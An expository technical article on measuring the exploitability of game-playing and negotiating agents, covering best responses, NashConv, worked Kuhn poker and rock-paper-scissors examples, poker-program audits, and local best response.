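# Measuring how exploitable AI agents are in games and negotiations

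## Exploitability and why win rates do not reveal it

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount it loses, compared with optimal play, to an opponent who knows the strategy and responds to it as well as possible. It indicates how much a well-prepared opponent could take from a software agent sent to bargain over a price, bid in an auction or play cards for money.

Developers usually judge game-playing and negotiating agents by playing them against each other, or against people, and adding up what they win. A good record is some reassurance, but it covers only the opponents the agent faced, and perhaps none of them looked for its weaknesses. Researchers who wrote poker programs ran into this problem early and developed ways to measure how much a determined opponent could win. Others now apply the same ideas to language models that play games and negotiate.

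### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In a game between players 1 and 2, each receives a payoff at the end, such as chips won or lost. We write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for their average payoffs. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so that $u_1 = -u_2$. Two-player poker is zero-sum. Most negotiations are not, because both sides can gain from a deal, so the definitions below need changes before they apply to those negotiations.

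Players often act without seeing everything. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the set of all histories of play that the player cannot tell apart. In poker, one information state covers every deal that differs only in the opponent's hidden cards. In chess nothing is hidden, so a player always knows the exact state of the game.

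A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each action in every information state the player can face, including those that almost never come up. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random, with set probabilities. Below, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' strategies, and $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is player 1's average payoff when the players use them.

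A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given, fixed opponent strategy. For player 2 facing $\pi_1$ it is

$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\max_{\pi_2'} \; u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only its own:

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2') \quad \text{for all } \pi_1', \pi_2'.$$

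In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play comes with a guarantee. Player 1 can be sure of a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that same amount. It is the game value:

$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Player 2's value is $v_2^* = -v_1^*$.

### Exploitability and NashConv

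The exploitability of player 1's strategy is the game value minus what the strategy earns against a best response:

$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1^* - u_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy secures the game value against everyone.

The subtraction matters because some seats are at a disadvantage even with optimal play. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated the values of five games with hidden information, including Dark Hex on a three-by-three board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's moves. The first player can always win, so the game's value to that player is 1. A second player who loses every game therefore has an exploitability of zero, because optimal play would have earned no more.

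Exploitability is measured against the worst opponent rather than a typical one because a worst-case guarantee requires no forecast of the agent's opponents. Rudolph and colleagues point out that tuning an agent for its average result requires knowing which opponents it will meet and how often. Finding that out may be impractical or impossible, and a stable mix of opponents may not exist.

For a pair of strategies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ the usual measure is NashConv. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, define it as the sum, over players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

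$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \Big[\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - u_1(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2') - u_2(\pi)\Big].$$

Each bracket is one player's regret: how much more its best alternative would have earned. In a zero-sum game $u_1(\pi) + u_2(\pi) = 0$, so the subtracted terms cancel and leave

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

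The game value has dropped out. The result still equals $\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) + \varepsilon_2(\pi_2)$. To see this, rewrite the exploitability of player 1's strategy as $v_1^* + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2')$, do the same for player 2, and add; the two game values sum to zero. (Timbers and colleagues give a similar derivation, but its last step as printed has lost a minus sign.)

Two best responses are enough to compute NashConv, even when the game value is unknown. This matters in big games, where nobody may know the value because finding it is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) uses the same fact for poker. Players swap seats after every hand, so the value of a pair of hands is zero, and an agent's exploitability is the average of what a best response wins from it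 in each seat.

Published figures follow different conventions, and a careless comparison can be off by a factor of two:

- **Sum over players.** In *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), "exploitability" means the undivided sum, which is NashConv.
- **Average over players.** Walton and Lisy divide NashConv by two, as do Rudolph and colleagues. The result is what a best-responding opponent wins per game if it plays each seat half the time.
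- **One seat only.** Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measure a single player's strategy against the game value, as in the formula for $\varepsilon_1$ above.

Timbers and colleagues mix up the two measures within a single paper. They define exploitability as the average, but their text gives 4.78 as the exploitability of an agent they trained for Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. Their table labels the same number as NashConv, so by their own definition the exploitability is half that, 2.39.

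### An agent that breaks even and is still exploitable

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is to play each action one third of the time (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). The value of the game is zero.

Now take an agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against the equilibrium player it breaks even, because every action does: whatever the agent throws, it wins, ties and loses equally often. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors:

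$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(+1) = -0.25.$$

Always playing rock would only tie with this agent on average, and always playing scissors would lose to it. Mixing the three moves can't do better than the best single move, so always playing paper is the best response and the agent's exploitability is 0.25 per game.

| Agent | Against the equilibrium player | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
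|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The first column shows that all three agents get the same results against a perfect opponent, although one is unbeatable and another loses every round to anyone who notices what it does.

The example also shows how the conventions differ. If both players use the 50/25/25 strategy, NashConv is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. If only player 1 uses it and player 2 plays the equilibrium, NashConv is 0.25 and the average is 0.125, while player 1's own exploitability is still 0.25. In the second case, player 1 has no regret because no strategy beats the equilibrium player. NashConv is 0.25 because player 2 could gain that much by switching to a best response against player 1.

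*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a test of poker agents run by a poker-training company, calls this sort of error a frequency mistake. The action belongs in equilibrium play, but the player takes it too often or too rarely. An equilibrium opponent gains nothing from a frequency mistake, but it does gain from actions that optimal play would never use and that lose money even against a perfect player. Rock-paper-scissors has no such actions but poker has many, so a near-perfect poker opponent does beat weak players, though usually by less than it could.

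Timbers and colleagues measured that shortfall. They played the Leduc agent mentioned above, which was trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, against a near-perfect strategy with an exploitability of about 0.00001. The near-perfect strategy won 0.72 a game. A best response would have won 2.39, so the match exposed about 30% of the agent's weakness. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the figure was more than 80%. The share depends on the game and the agent, and it cannot be calculated from the match result alone.

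### Why poker, and how to read its numbers

Poker became the main testing ground for this work because hidden cards make mixed strategies necessary. A player who raises only with strong cards reveals that strength by raising. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) trace interest in such games to John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who thought games without hidden information were a poor likeness of life: "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". They also explain that correct play is hard to compute because it depends on which cards the opponent probably holds. The opponent's earlier bets give evidence about those cards, but interpreting the bets depends on what the opponent believed about the player's own cards.

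Poker was also practical to study. The two-player game is zero-sum, so the definitions apply without changes. Scores are in chips, so they measure how large a weakness is, not just whether it exists. From 2006 to 2018, the Annual Computer Poker Competition regularly supplied serious programs to test.

The standard game is heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player pays a forced bet called the small blind and the other pays the big blind, which is twice as large. They swap blinds after every hand. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth and a fifth, with another round of betting after each of these three deals. On their turn, players can fold and give up the pot, call (match) the other's bet, or raise it. If there is no bet to call, they can check (pass). If neither player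 folds, each makes the best five-card hand they can from their two private cards and the five shared ones, and the better hand wins the pot.

In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Moravčík and colleagues put limit hold'em at just under $10^{14}$ decision points and no-limit at more than $10^{160}$. The limit game is barely small enough to compute an exact best response, and the no-limit game is far too large.

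Researchers normally reset the chips before every hand so that each hand is a separate game. Provost and colleagues, for instance, use blinds of 50 and 100 chips and give each player 20,000 chips (200 big blinds).

The usual unit for results is big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100. Older papers use milliblinds per game, or thousandths of a big blind per hand; 10 of these equal 1 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 a hand, or 75 bb/100. An agent that loses more than this would do better to fold everything. Provost and colleagues say that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, so an agent that loses 20 bb/100 is losing at four times the rate at which a good professional expects to win.

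### Results depend on who was in the room

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Results that form a cycle like this are non-transitive, and no single ranking can describe them. An agent's average win rate then depends on which opponents it plays.

In a rock-paper-scissors league with two opponents who always play scissors and one who always plays paper, an agent that always plays rock averages a third of a point per game. It ranks above the equilibrium player, who averages zero, even though no agent is more exploitable. If a second paper player replaces one of the scissors players, always-rock's average drops to minus one third, though its strategy hasn't changed.

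Real poker programs show a milder gap between win rate and exploitability. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of limit hold'em programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. Two of them, Hyperborean.IRO and PULPO, lost to the top-ranked entry by similar amounts, 0.3 and 0.9 big blinds per 100 hands. A best response would win 13.5 big blinds per 100 hands from Hyperborean.IRO and 39.9 from PULPO.

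The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models against each other at no-limit hold'em for 900,000 hands. Grok 4 came third, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its total came from large wins over particular opponents, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9 bb/100, but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

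That does not prove there is a circle, because a player can win more matches without winning more chips, and vice versa. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 strategy games for language models, the ranking by wins had a correlation of only 0.77 with the ranking by chips. But the Game Arena totals do show how much one weak entrant can contribute to another entrant's place in the table.

Other data fit a single ranking much better. In GENSTRAT, the higher-ranked model came out ahead in chips in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. *SocialGym* (2026), which tests models in multi-player social games, compared each model's win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the predictions of Elo, a rating system that assumes results depend only on the difference in strength. The actual and predicted win rates were within two percentage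 points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no circles among the models in their data for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion.

Rudolph and colleagues could compute both measures exactly. They compared seven training methods across their five games, and the methods that produced less exploitable agents also tended to win head-to-head. Win rates are therefore informative, and in many pools they rank agents in roughly the right order.

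Win rates cannot rule out an opponent outside the pool who would beat the agent. A league made up only of rock and scissors players has an orderly ranking, with rock at the top every season, until a paper player joins and beats the champion every time. The orderly results for language models come from general-purpose models playing as they normally do. Exploitability concerns opponents that have trained against a particular rival to find out what beats it, and none of these models had.

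### What the worst case leaves out

A player with low exploitability can still win little. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against an agent that always plays rock, though it could win every round by playing paper. Li and Huang note that equilibrium play secures the game value but gives up the extra profit that a flawed opponent offers, and that a player who pursues this profit must leave equilibrium and can become exploitable.

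PULPO, the standard example from poker, was among the more exploitable programs that Johanson and colleagues examined, because its designers gave up safety for better results against weak opponents. Yet it won the part of the 2010 competition that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Someone choosing an agent to play known, mostly weak opponents might reasonably prefer PULPO to a safer program.

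Exploitability also does not measure how hard the exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both are maximally exploitable, though the first is a far better player. The problem is worst in games like chess, where nothing is hidden and a single flaw can lose the whole game. To address it, they train an opponent against the agent and record how much training the opponent needs before it starts to win.

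Exploitability is defined against an opponent who knows the full strategy. The least exploitable program in the 2011 calculations could lose 13.5 bb/100 to such an opponent, more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win, but Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary without that knowledge was unlikely to win as much. How hard an agent is to exploit in practice therefore depends on how much access opponents have to it. A poker program on a private server reveals a little information with each hand it plays. A negotiating agent built on a public language model is more exposed, because the other side may be able to rent the same model and practise against it for as long as it likes.

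## Computing an exact best response, and what it showed about poker programs

Anyone with a complete copy of an agent's strategy can, in principle, calculate exactly how much the agent could lose. Once the strategy is fixed, the agent's moves are random events with known probabilities, like cards dealt from a shuffled deck, so finding the best reply becomes a one-player problem. A computer can solve it in a single pass through the game, but the size of the game makes this difficult. Until 2011, nobody had done the calculation for a serious program in a form of poker that people actually play.

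### The calculation step by step

Johanson and colleagues describe the standard method as a walk through the game tree, a branching diagram of every way a hand can go from the first deal to the last bet. Suppose player 1's strategy is fixed and player 2 wants the best response to it.

1. Going down the tree, the program keeps a weight $w(h)$ for every history $h$: the probability of the deal multiplied by the probabilities of player 1's actions so far. It leaves out player 2's actions, since player 2 is free to choose them.
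2. Where the game ends, the program takes each set $I$ of histories that player 2 cannot tell apart and adds up player 2's payoffs, each times its weight: $V(I) = \sum_{h \in I} w(h)\,u_2(h)$.
3. It then works back up. At player 1's decisions and at deals of cards, it adds the values of the branches, whose weights already contain the probabilities. At player 2's decisions it keeps the action with the highest value, and it must pick one action for the whole information state.
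4. The value that reaches the top of the tree is what the best response earns on average. The actions kept along the way are the best response itself.

Running this once for each seat gives the agent's exploitability.

### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Player 1 can check or bet one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose one chip, or call. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, and the player with the higher card wins one chip. If player 2 bets instead, player 1 must fold or call.

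An example agent, playing as player 1, always bets with a king. With a queen, it always checks, and if player 2 then bets, it calls half the time. With a jack, it bets as a bluff half the time and otherwise checks, then folds if player 2 bets.

The six possible deals are equally likely, so the weights become simple counts if we imagine 12 hands, two of each deal. Player 2 has six information states, one for each combination of its own card and player 1's first action. The values below are player 2's winnings in chips over the 12 hands.

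| Player 2 holds | Player 1 has | Player 1's possible cards | Fold or check | Call or bet | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | king in 2 hands | −2 | −4 | fold |
| Jack | checked | queen in 2 | −2 | −1 | bet |
| Queen | bet | jack in 1, king in 2 | −3 | −2 | call |
| Queen | checked | jack in 1 | +1 | +1 | either |
| King | bet | jack in 1 | −1 | +2 | call |
| King | checked | jack in 1, queen in 2 | +3 | +4 | bet |

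In the last row, a bet earns four chips. The opponent folds the jack and one of the two queens, losing one chip each time, and calls with the other queen, losing two. In the third row, folding loses one chip in each of three hands, for a total of three. Calling wins two chips once and loses two chips twice, for a net loss of two, so player 2 should call even though the call will usually lose.

The best actions add up to +2 chips over 12 hands, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. Under optimal play, player 2 earns 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the agent's exploitability is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9, or about 0.111 chips per hand.

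At equilibrium, a player 1 who bets every king bluffs with a third of its jacks and calls with two thirds of its queens. This agent errs only in how often it makes such plays, so an equilibrium player 2 still wins just 1/18 of a chip per hand from it.

The third row also shows why the program must choose one action per information state. If it could choose separately for each hidden card, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, and that row would come to 0 instead of −2. The total would double to 4 chips. A real player 2 could not do this, because it cannot tell the two situations apart. For the same reason, Timbers and colleagues keep their trained opponents from using the real hidden cards in their search. The size of the error would also vary between agents. A perfect player 1 who bets every king would seem to have an exploitability of 1/6, more than the flawed agent's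 true 1/9.

### From three cards to Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues count $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states in heads-up limit hold'em. A program that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years for one pass. They got the time down to about a day with four changes:

- **Shared information.** At any point a player could hold up to 1,326 different pairs of private cards. Player 1 cannot see which pair player 2 has, so its betting cannot depend on it. The program looks up player 1's strategy once and uses it to value all of player 2's possible hands together. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
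- **Sorted hands.** Comparing every hand with every other at the end of the game is slow. The program sorts the hands by strength and keeps running totals of how many are weaker and stronger, with a correction for pairs of hands that would need the same card. This step runs 7.7 times faster than direct comparison.
- **Equivalent suits.** A two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades until other cards make the suit matter. Merging such cases shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5.
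- **Parallel work.** After the first betting round the game splits into 24,570 pieces that do not affect one another. Each takes about four and a half minutes, or 76 days in all on one processor and just over a day on 72.

The result is still exact as long as the agent treats equivalent suits alike. The shortcut for the end of the game also applies outside card games. The paper's example is a negotiation in which a player may have private information about many possible deals, but only the information about the deal reached affects the payoff.

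They then measured seven entries from the 2010 competition, with the cooperation of the programs' authors. These included Hyperborean.IRO and PULPO from the earlier comparison. The right-hand column shows each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry.

| Program | Exploitability (bb/100) | Result against Rockhopper (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always raise | 369.8 | |
| Always call | 116.3 | |
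| Always fold | 75.0 | |
| Littlerock | 42.2 | −7.7 |
| PULPO | 39.9 | −0.9 |
| GS6.IRO | 31.8 | −3.7 |
| Rockhopper | 30.0 | |
| GGValuta | 23.7 | −0.7 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 14.1 | −0.1 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | 13.5 | −0.3 |

Against a best response, Littlerock would lose more than half as much as a player who folds every hand. Rockhopper had a small edge over both Hyperborean programs in matches, even though it was more than twice as exploitable as either. The match results still gave some indication of exploitability, since the two programs that lost heavily to Rockhopper were both more exploitable than it was.

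### Abstraction, and how a better model can give a worse strategy

Much of this weakness came from how designers built the programs. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so most designers solved a smaller version, called an abstraction, and used the solution in the real game. An abstraction can merge information states, for instance by treating hands of similar strength as the same hand. It can also remove actions, such as most of the possible bet sizes in no-limit poker. As computers and algorithms improved, teams solved larger and finer abstractions and expected the resulting strategies to be less exploitable.

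*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that this expectation can fail. It used Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to compute everything exactly. In one abstraction, neither player could tell a jack from a queen when receiving a private card, and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. An abstraction can have several equilibria, but the choice among them does not explain the rise, because even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game came to 358. Adding bet sizes could also increase exploitability. In a no-limit version where players could only bet all their chips, exploitability was 238, and adding a bet the size of the pot raised it to 373.

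They explain the effect with a game small enough to solve by hand. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the row player wins.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best to play B eight times out of nine, which guarantees about 5.33. If the abstraction contains only columns a and b, any strategy that plays B at least five eighths of the time is optimal, including the full game's optimal strategy. The worst of these strategies has an exploitability of 1.58. Adding column c makes B look less attractive, and the new solution plays B only six times out of eleven. Against column d, which the abstraction still omits, that strategy earns just 3.27, so its exploitability is 2.06. The abstraction is now closer to the full game, but its solution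 is worse because it includes the column where B does worst and omits the one where A does worst.

Giving the agent itself more options can also hurt. If the row player can choose only B and the opponent can choose only c, the row player plays B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If A is added, the row player switches to A because it wins 8 against c, but A wins nothing in the full game when the opponent plays d.

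Waugh and colleagues proved that refinement is safe in one case, when the opponent in the abstraction keeps every option and all the information of the real game. Solving then minimises the agent's real exploitability, and giving the agent a finer view cannot increase it. In Leduc poker, an agent that could not see its own card until the shared card appeared had an exploitability of 219 when solved against such an opponent. An agent that saw everything, but whose opponent had the finer card abstraction, had an exploitability of 491. At least in this game, modelling the opponent fully mattered more than letting the agent see all its own cards.

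Abstraction worked better in limit hold'em than the Leduc results suggested. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and with each one, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies. They found a different problem when they solved abstractions with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two copies of a program play each other repeatedly. At every information state, CFR records how much better each action would have done and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. The average of the strategies it has played approaches an equilibrium of the game it is solving. As CFR ran on an abstraction, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then rose slowly and steadily, even though exploitability in the abstraction kept falling. The strategy was becoming more closely fitted to an opponent limited by the same abstraction. Deliberately altering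 the game being solved, by adding a 4% bonus for winning a pot, lowered exploitability in the real game from 26.7 to 26.1 bb/100. Johanson and colleagues suspect that this change hid some of the errors that the abstraction had introduced.

The remedy was to train the agent against an opponent that was not restricted to the abstraction. Storing a complete strategy for such an opponent would take too much memory. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) therefore introduced CFR-BR, an algorithm that samples one part of the game at a time, computes the opponent's best response there and then discards it. CFR-BR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 3.7 bb/100, compared with 10.6 for the 2011 Hyperborean program, which used the same abstraction. About two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from how its designers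 had solved the abstraction, and they could have removed that part without using a finer abstraction.

### What it meant to solve limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced that they had solved the full game without abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of that announcement, describes the method. The game has $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information states even after merging equivalent suits. Their algorithm, CFR+, goes through the whole tree on every iteration and never lets a recorded regret fall below zero, so an action that once looked poor is used again as soon as it proves worthwhile. The run took 68.5 days on 200 computers, or about 900 processor-years. Using the 2011 best-response method, they found that the resulting strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.0986 bb/100, less than one hundredth of the figure for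 the 2011 Hyperborean program.

They called the game "essentially weakly solved". Weakly solved means that there is a strategy that secures the game value from the first deal, for both seats. "Essentially" refers to the exploitability that remains, and they gave it a definite limit. Imagine someone who knows Cepheus's strategy perfectly, makes no mistakes, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide an average loss, in big blinds per hand, of up to

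$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.001.$$

This is 0.1 bb/100, slightly more than Cepheus can lose on average. The best possible opponent against Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead after a lifetime of play.

The calculation also bounded the value of the game. Under optimal play, the dealer, who pays the small blind in heads-up play, wins between 8.77 and 8.97 bb/100. The lower limit is the least Cepheus can win on average as the dealer, and the upper limit is the most it can lose on average in the other seat. The gap between them is Cepheus's NashConv, which is twice its exploitability.

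With a nearly perfect player available, Bowling and colleagues could go back and compare the older programs' exploitability with their losses to it.

| Program | Exploitability (bb/100) | Loss to Cepheus (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 26.7 | 2.25 ± 0.27 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 44.1 | 1.89 ± 0.26 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 13.5 | 1.08 ± 0.25 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 10.6 | 0.80 ± 0.24 |
| CFR-BR | 3.7 | 0.92 ± 0.26 |

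Cepheus won between 4% and 25% of what a best response would have won. The 2009 program seemed better than its predecessor but was 65% more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about the whole game. The matches also showed no clear difference between CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011, although one was almost three times as exploitable as the other. Each match took two million hands, with every deal played twice from opposite seats to reduce luck. In an ordinary match of 100,000 hands, the margin of error would have been larger than any of the losses in the table.

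### Exact measurements of code written by language models

Researchers still use exact best responses, now to test programs written by language models. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score well. The 2026 paper *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* used exploitability as the score, measured in a set of small games. The model received the code of a learning algorithm with the instruction "Modify the following code to improve fitness (reduce exploitability)".

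In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) selected programs by their results against opponents in 50 games and used exploitability only as an independent test. The language model wrote C++ code for tree search, a method that simulates many continuations before each move, but did not play the games. In games with hidden information, the search starts its simulations from a guess at the hidden cards or dice.

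To measure such an agent, they had to turn it into a complete strategy. They ran the search 20 times at every information state, averaged the action probabilities, and computed an exact best response to the resulting table. Kuhn poker has 12 information states, their version of Leduc poker has 936, and Liar's Dice with one die per player has 24,576. The figures below are for agents running 1,000 simulations per move. They are averaged over the two seats and given in each game's own units.

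| Agent | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Search rules written by the model | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| The same, plus its move and position estimates | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus its guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

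The first entry is easy to check by hand. Against random play in Kuhn poker, the steps described earlier give a best response worth 5/12 of a chip in one seat and 1/2 in the other, which average 0.458. The Leduc column also shows that the 2.39 reported earlier for the reinforcement-learning agent that Timbers and colleagues trained is slightly worse than random play.

The search rules written by the model clearly improved on standard search in the two poker games. In Leduc poker they did better with 100 simulations per move than standard search did with 1,000. In Liar's Dice the advantage had almost disappeared by 1,000 simulations. All the search agents remained far from equilibrium, and even the best result in each column is roughly 10 to 20 times the figure for a short run of CFR. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the search's tendency to settle on a single action as simulations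 increase, which makes it predictable.

The model had written code that guessed an opponent's cards from the opponent's actions. This worked against the opponents in the selection process, but a best-responding opponent can act to mislead the code. Adding the code raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.907 to 1.207, but results varied a lot between runs, and the average increase across all settings was only 0.059. The evidence that the guesses gave no protection in the larger games is stronger than the evidence that they did great harm.

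An audit like this needs the agent's action probabilities in every situation, including rare ones. This is practical for a program because the auditor can freeze it, place it in any situation, run it as often as necessary and replace one component to see where a weakness comes from. The Liar's Dice table took about 490,000 searches for each version of the agent. For a prompted language model, the same table would take about 490,000 model calls, and 20 answers per situation would give only a rough estimate of the probabilities. A change to the prompt's wording or an update to the model could also make the table out of date. The full calculation is therefore practical for prompted models mainly in very small games.

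An exact best response can be impractical to compute even with the program's code. Bowling and colleagues could not measure PsOpti4, a hold'em program from 2003, because it took too long to choose its actions. The more common obstacle is the size of the game. Li and colleagues put the limit of their method at about 100,000 information states. The hold'em researchers handled far larger games with techniques tailored to poker, but for no-limit hold'em no one can compute more than a lower bound on exploitability.

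## Estimating exploitability when the game is too large to search

No opponent can win more from an agent than a best response does. What an opponent wins, less the game value, is therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, even in games where nobody can compute a best response. In the notation used earlier,

$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2') - v_2^* \;\ge\; u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) - v_2^* \quad \text{for every } \pi_2.$$

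In poker, where the players swap seats, the game value is zero, so an opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If a program wins 20 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) from an agent in the long run, the agent's exploitability is at least 20 bb/100, even if the program is crude and loses to every other opponent.

A failed attack doesn't show whether the agent has no serious weakness or the program missed one. If the program loses to the agent, the resulting lower bound on exploitability is negative, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

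No-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so bounds of this kind are all anyone can get. Timbers and colleagues put Go at about $10^{170}$. Even counting the situations in no-limit takes a computer. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) explains that a single formula gives the total for limit poker because the betting splits neatly into rounds, but no-limit betting does not split this way.

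### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes local best response (LBR), an attacker simple enough to run against full-size no-limit poker programs. LBR plays ordinary hands against the agent. It requires a copy of the agent that gives the probability of each action for any hand the agent might hold.

1. LBR keeps a probability for every pair of private cards the agent could have. At the start of a hand all pairs are equally likely, apart from those that include LBR's own cards.
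2. Each time the agent acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the agent would take this action with it, then rescales so that the total is one. This is Bayes' rule, and it involves no approximation.
3. On its own turn, LBR goes through all the shared cards that could still come and calculates $w$, its chance of having the better hand at the end.
4. It values each action as if both players would check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding is worth zero. With a pot of $P$ and $c$ chips to call, calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. For a raise of $a$ chips, LBR works out the chance $f$ that the agent folds and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that stay in. The raise is worth $fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,]$.
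5. LBR takes the action with the highest value, and folds if no action is worth more than zero.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and LBR would win a showdown 40% of the time. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the agent would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 10, and LBR would beat the remaining hands a quarter of the time, the bet is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (0.25 \times 20 - 0.75 \times 10) = 5.$$

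So LBR bets with a hand that usually loses, because this agent folds too often.

The estimate is LBR's average winnings over many hands. LBR makes only legal moves and uses only what a real opponent with a copy of the agent could know, so on average it cannot win more than a best response. The assumption in step 4 is usually false, which can make LBR play badly and lower the estimate, but can't raise the estimate above the agent's true exploitability.

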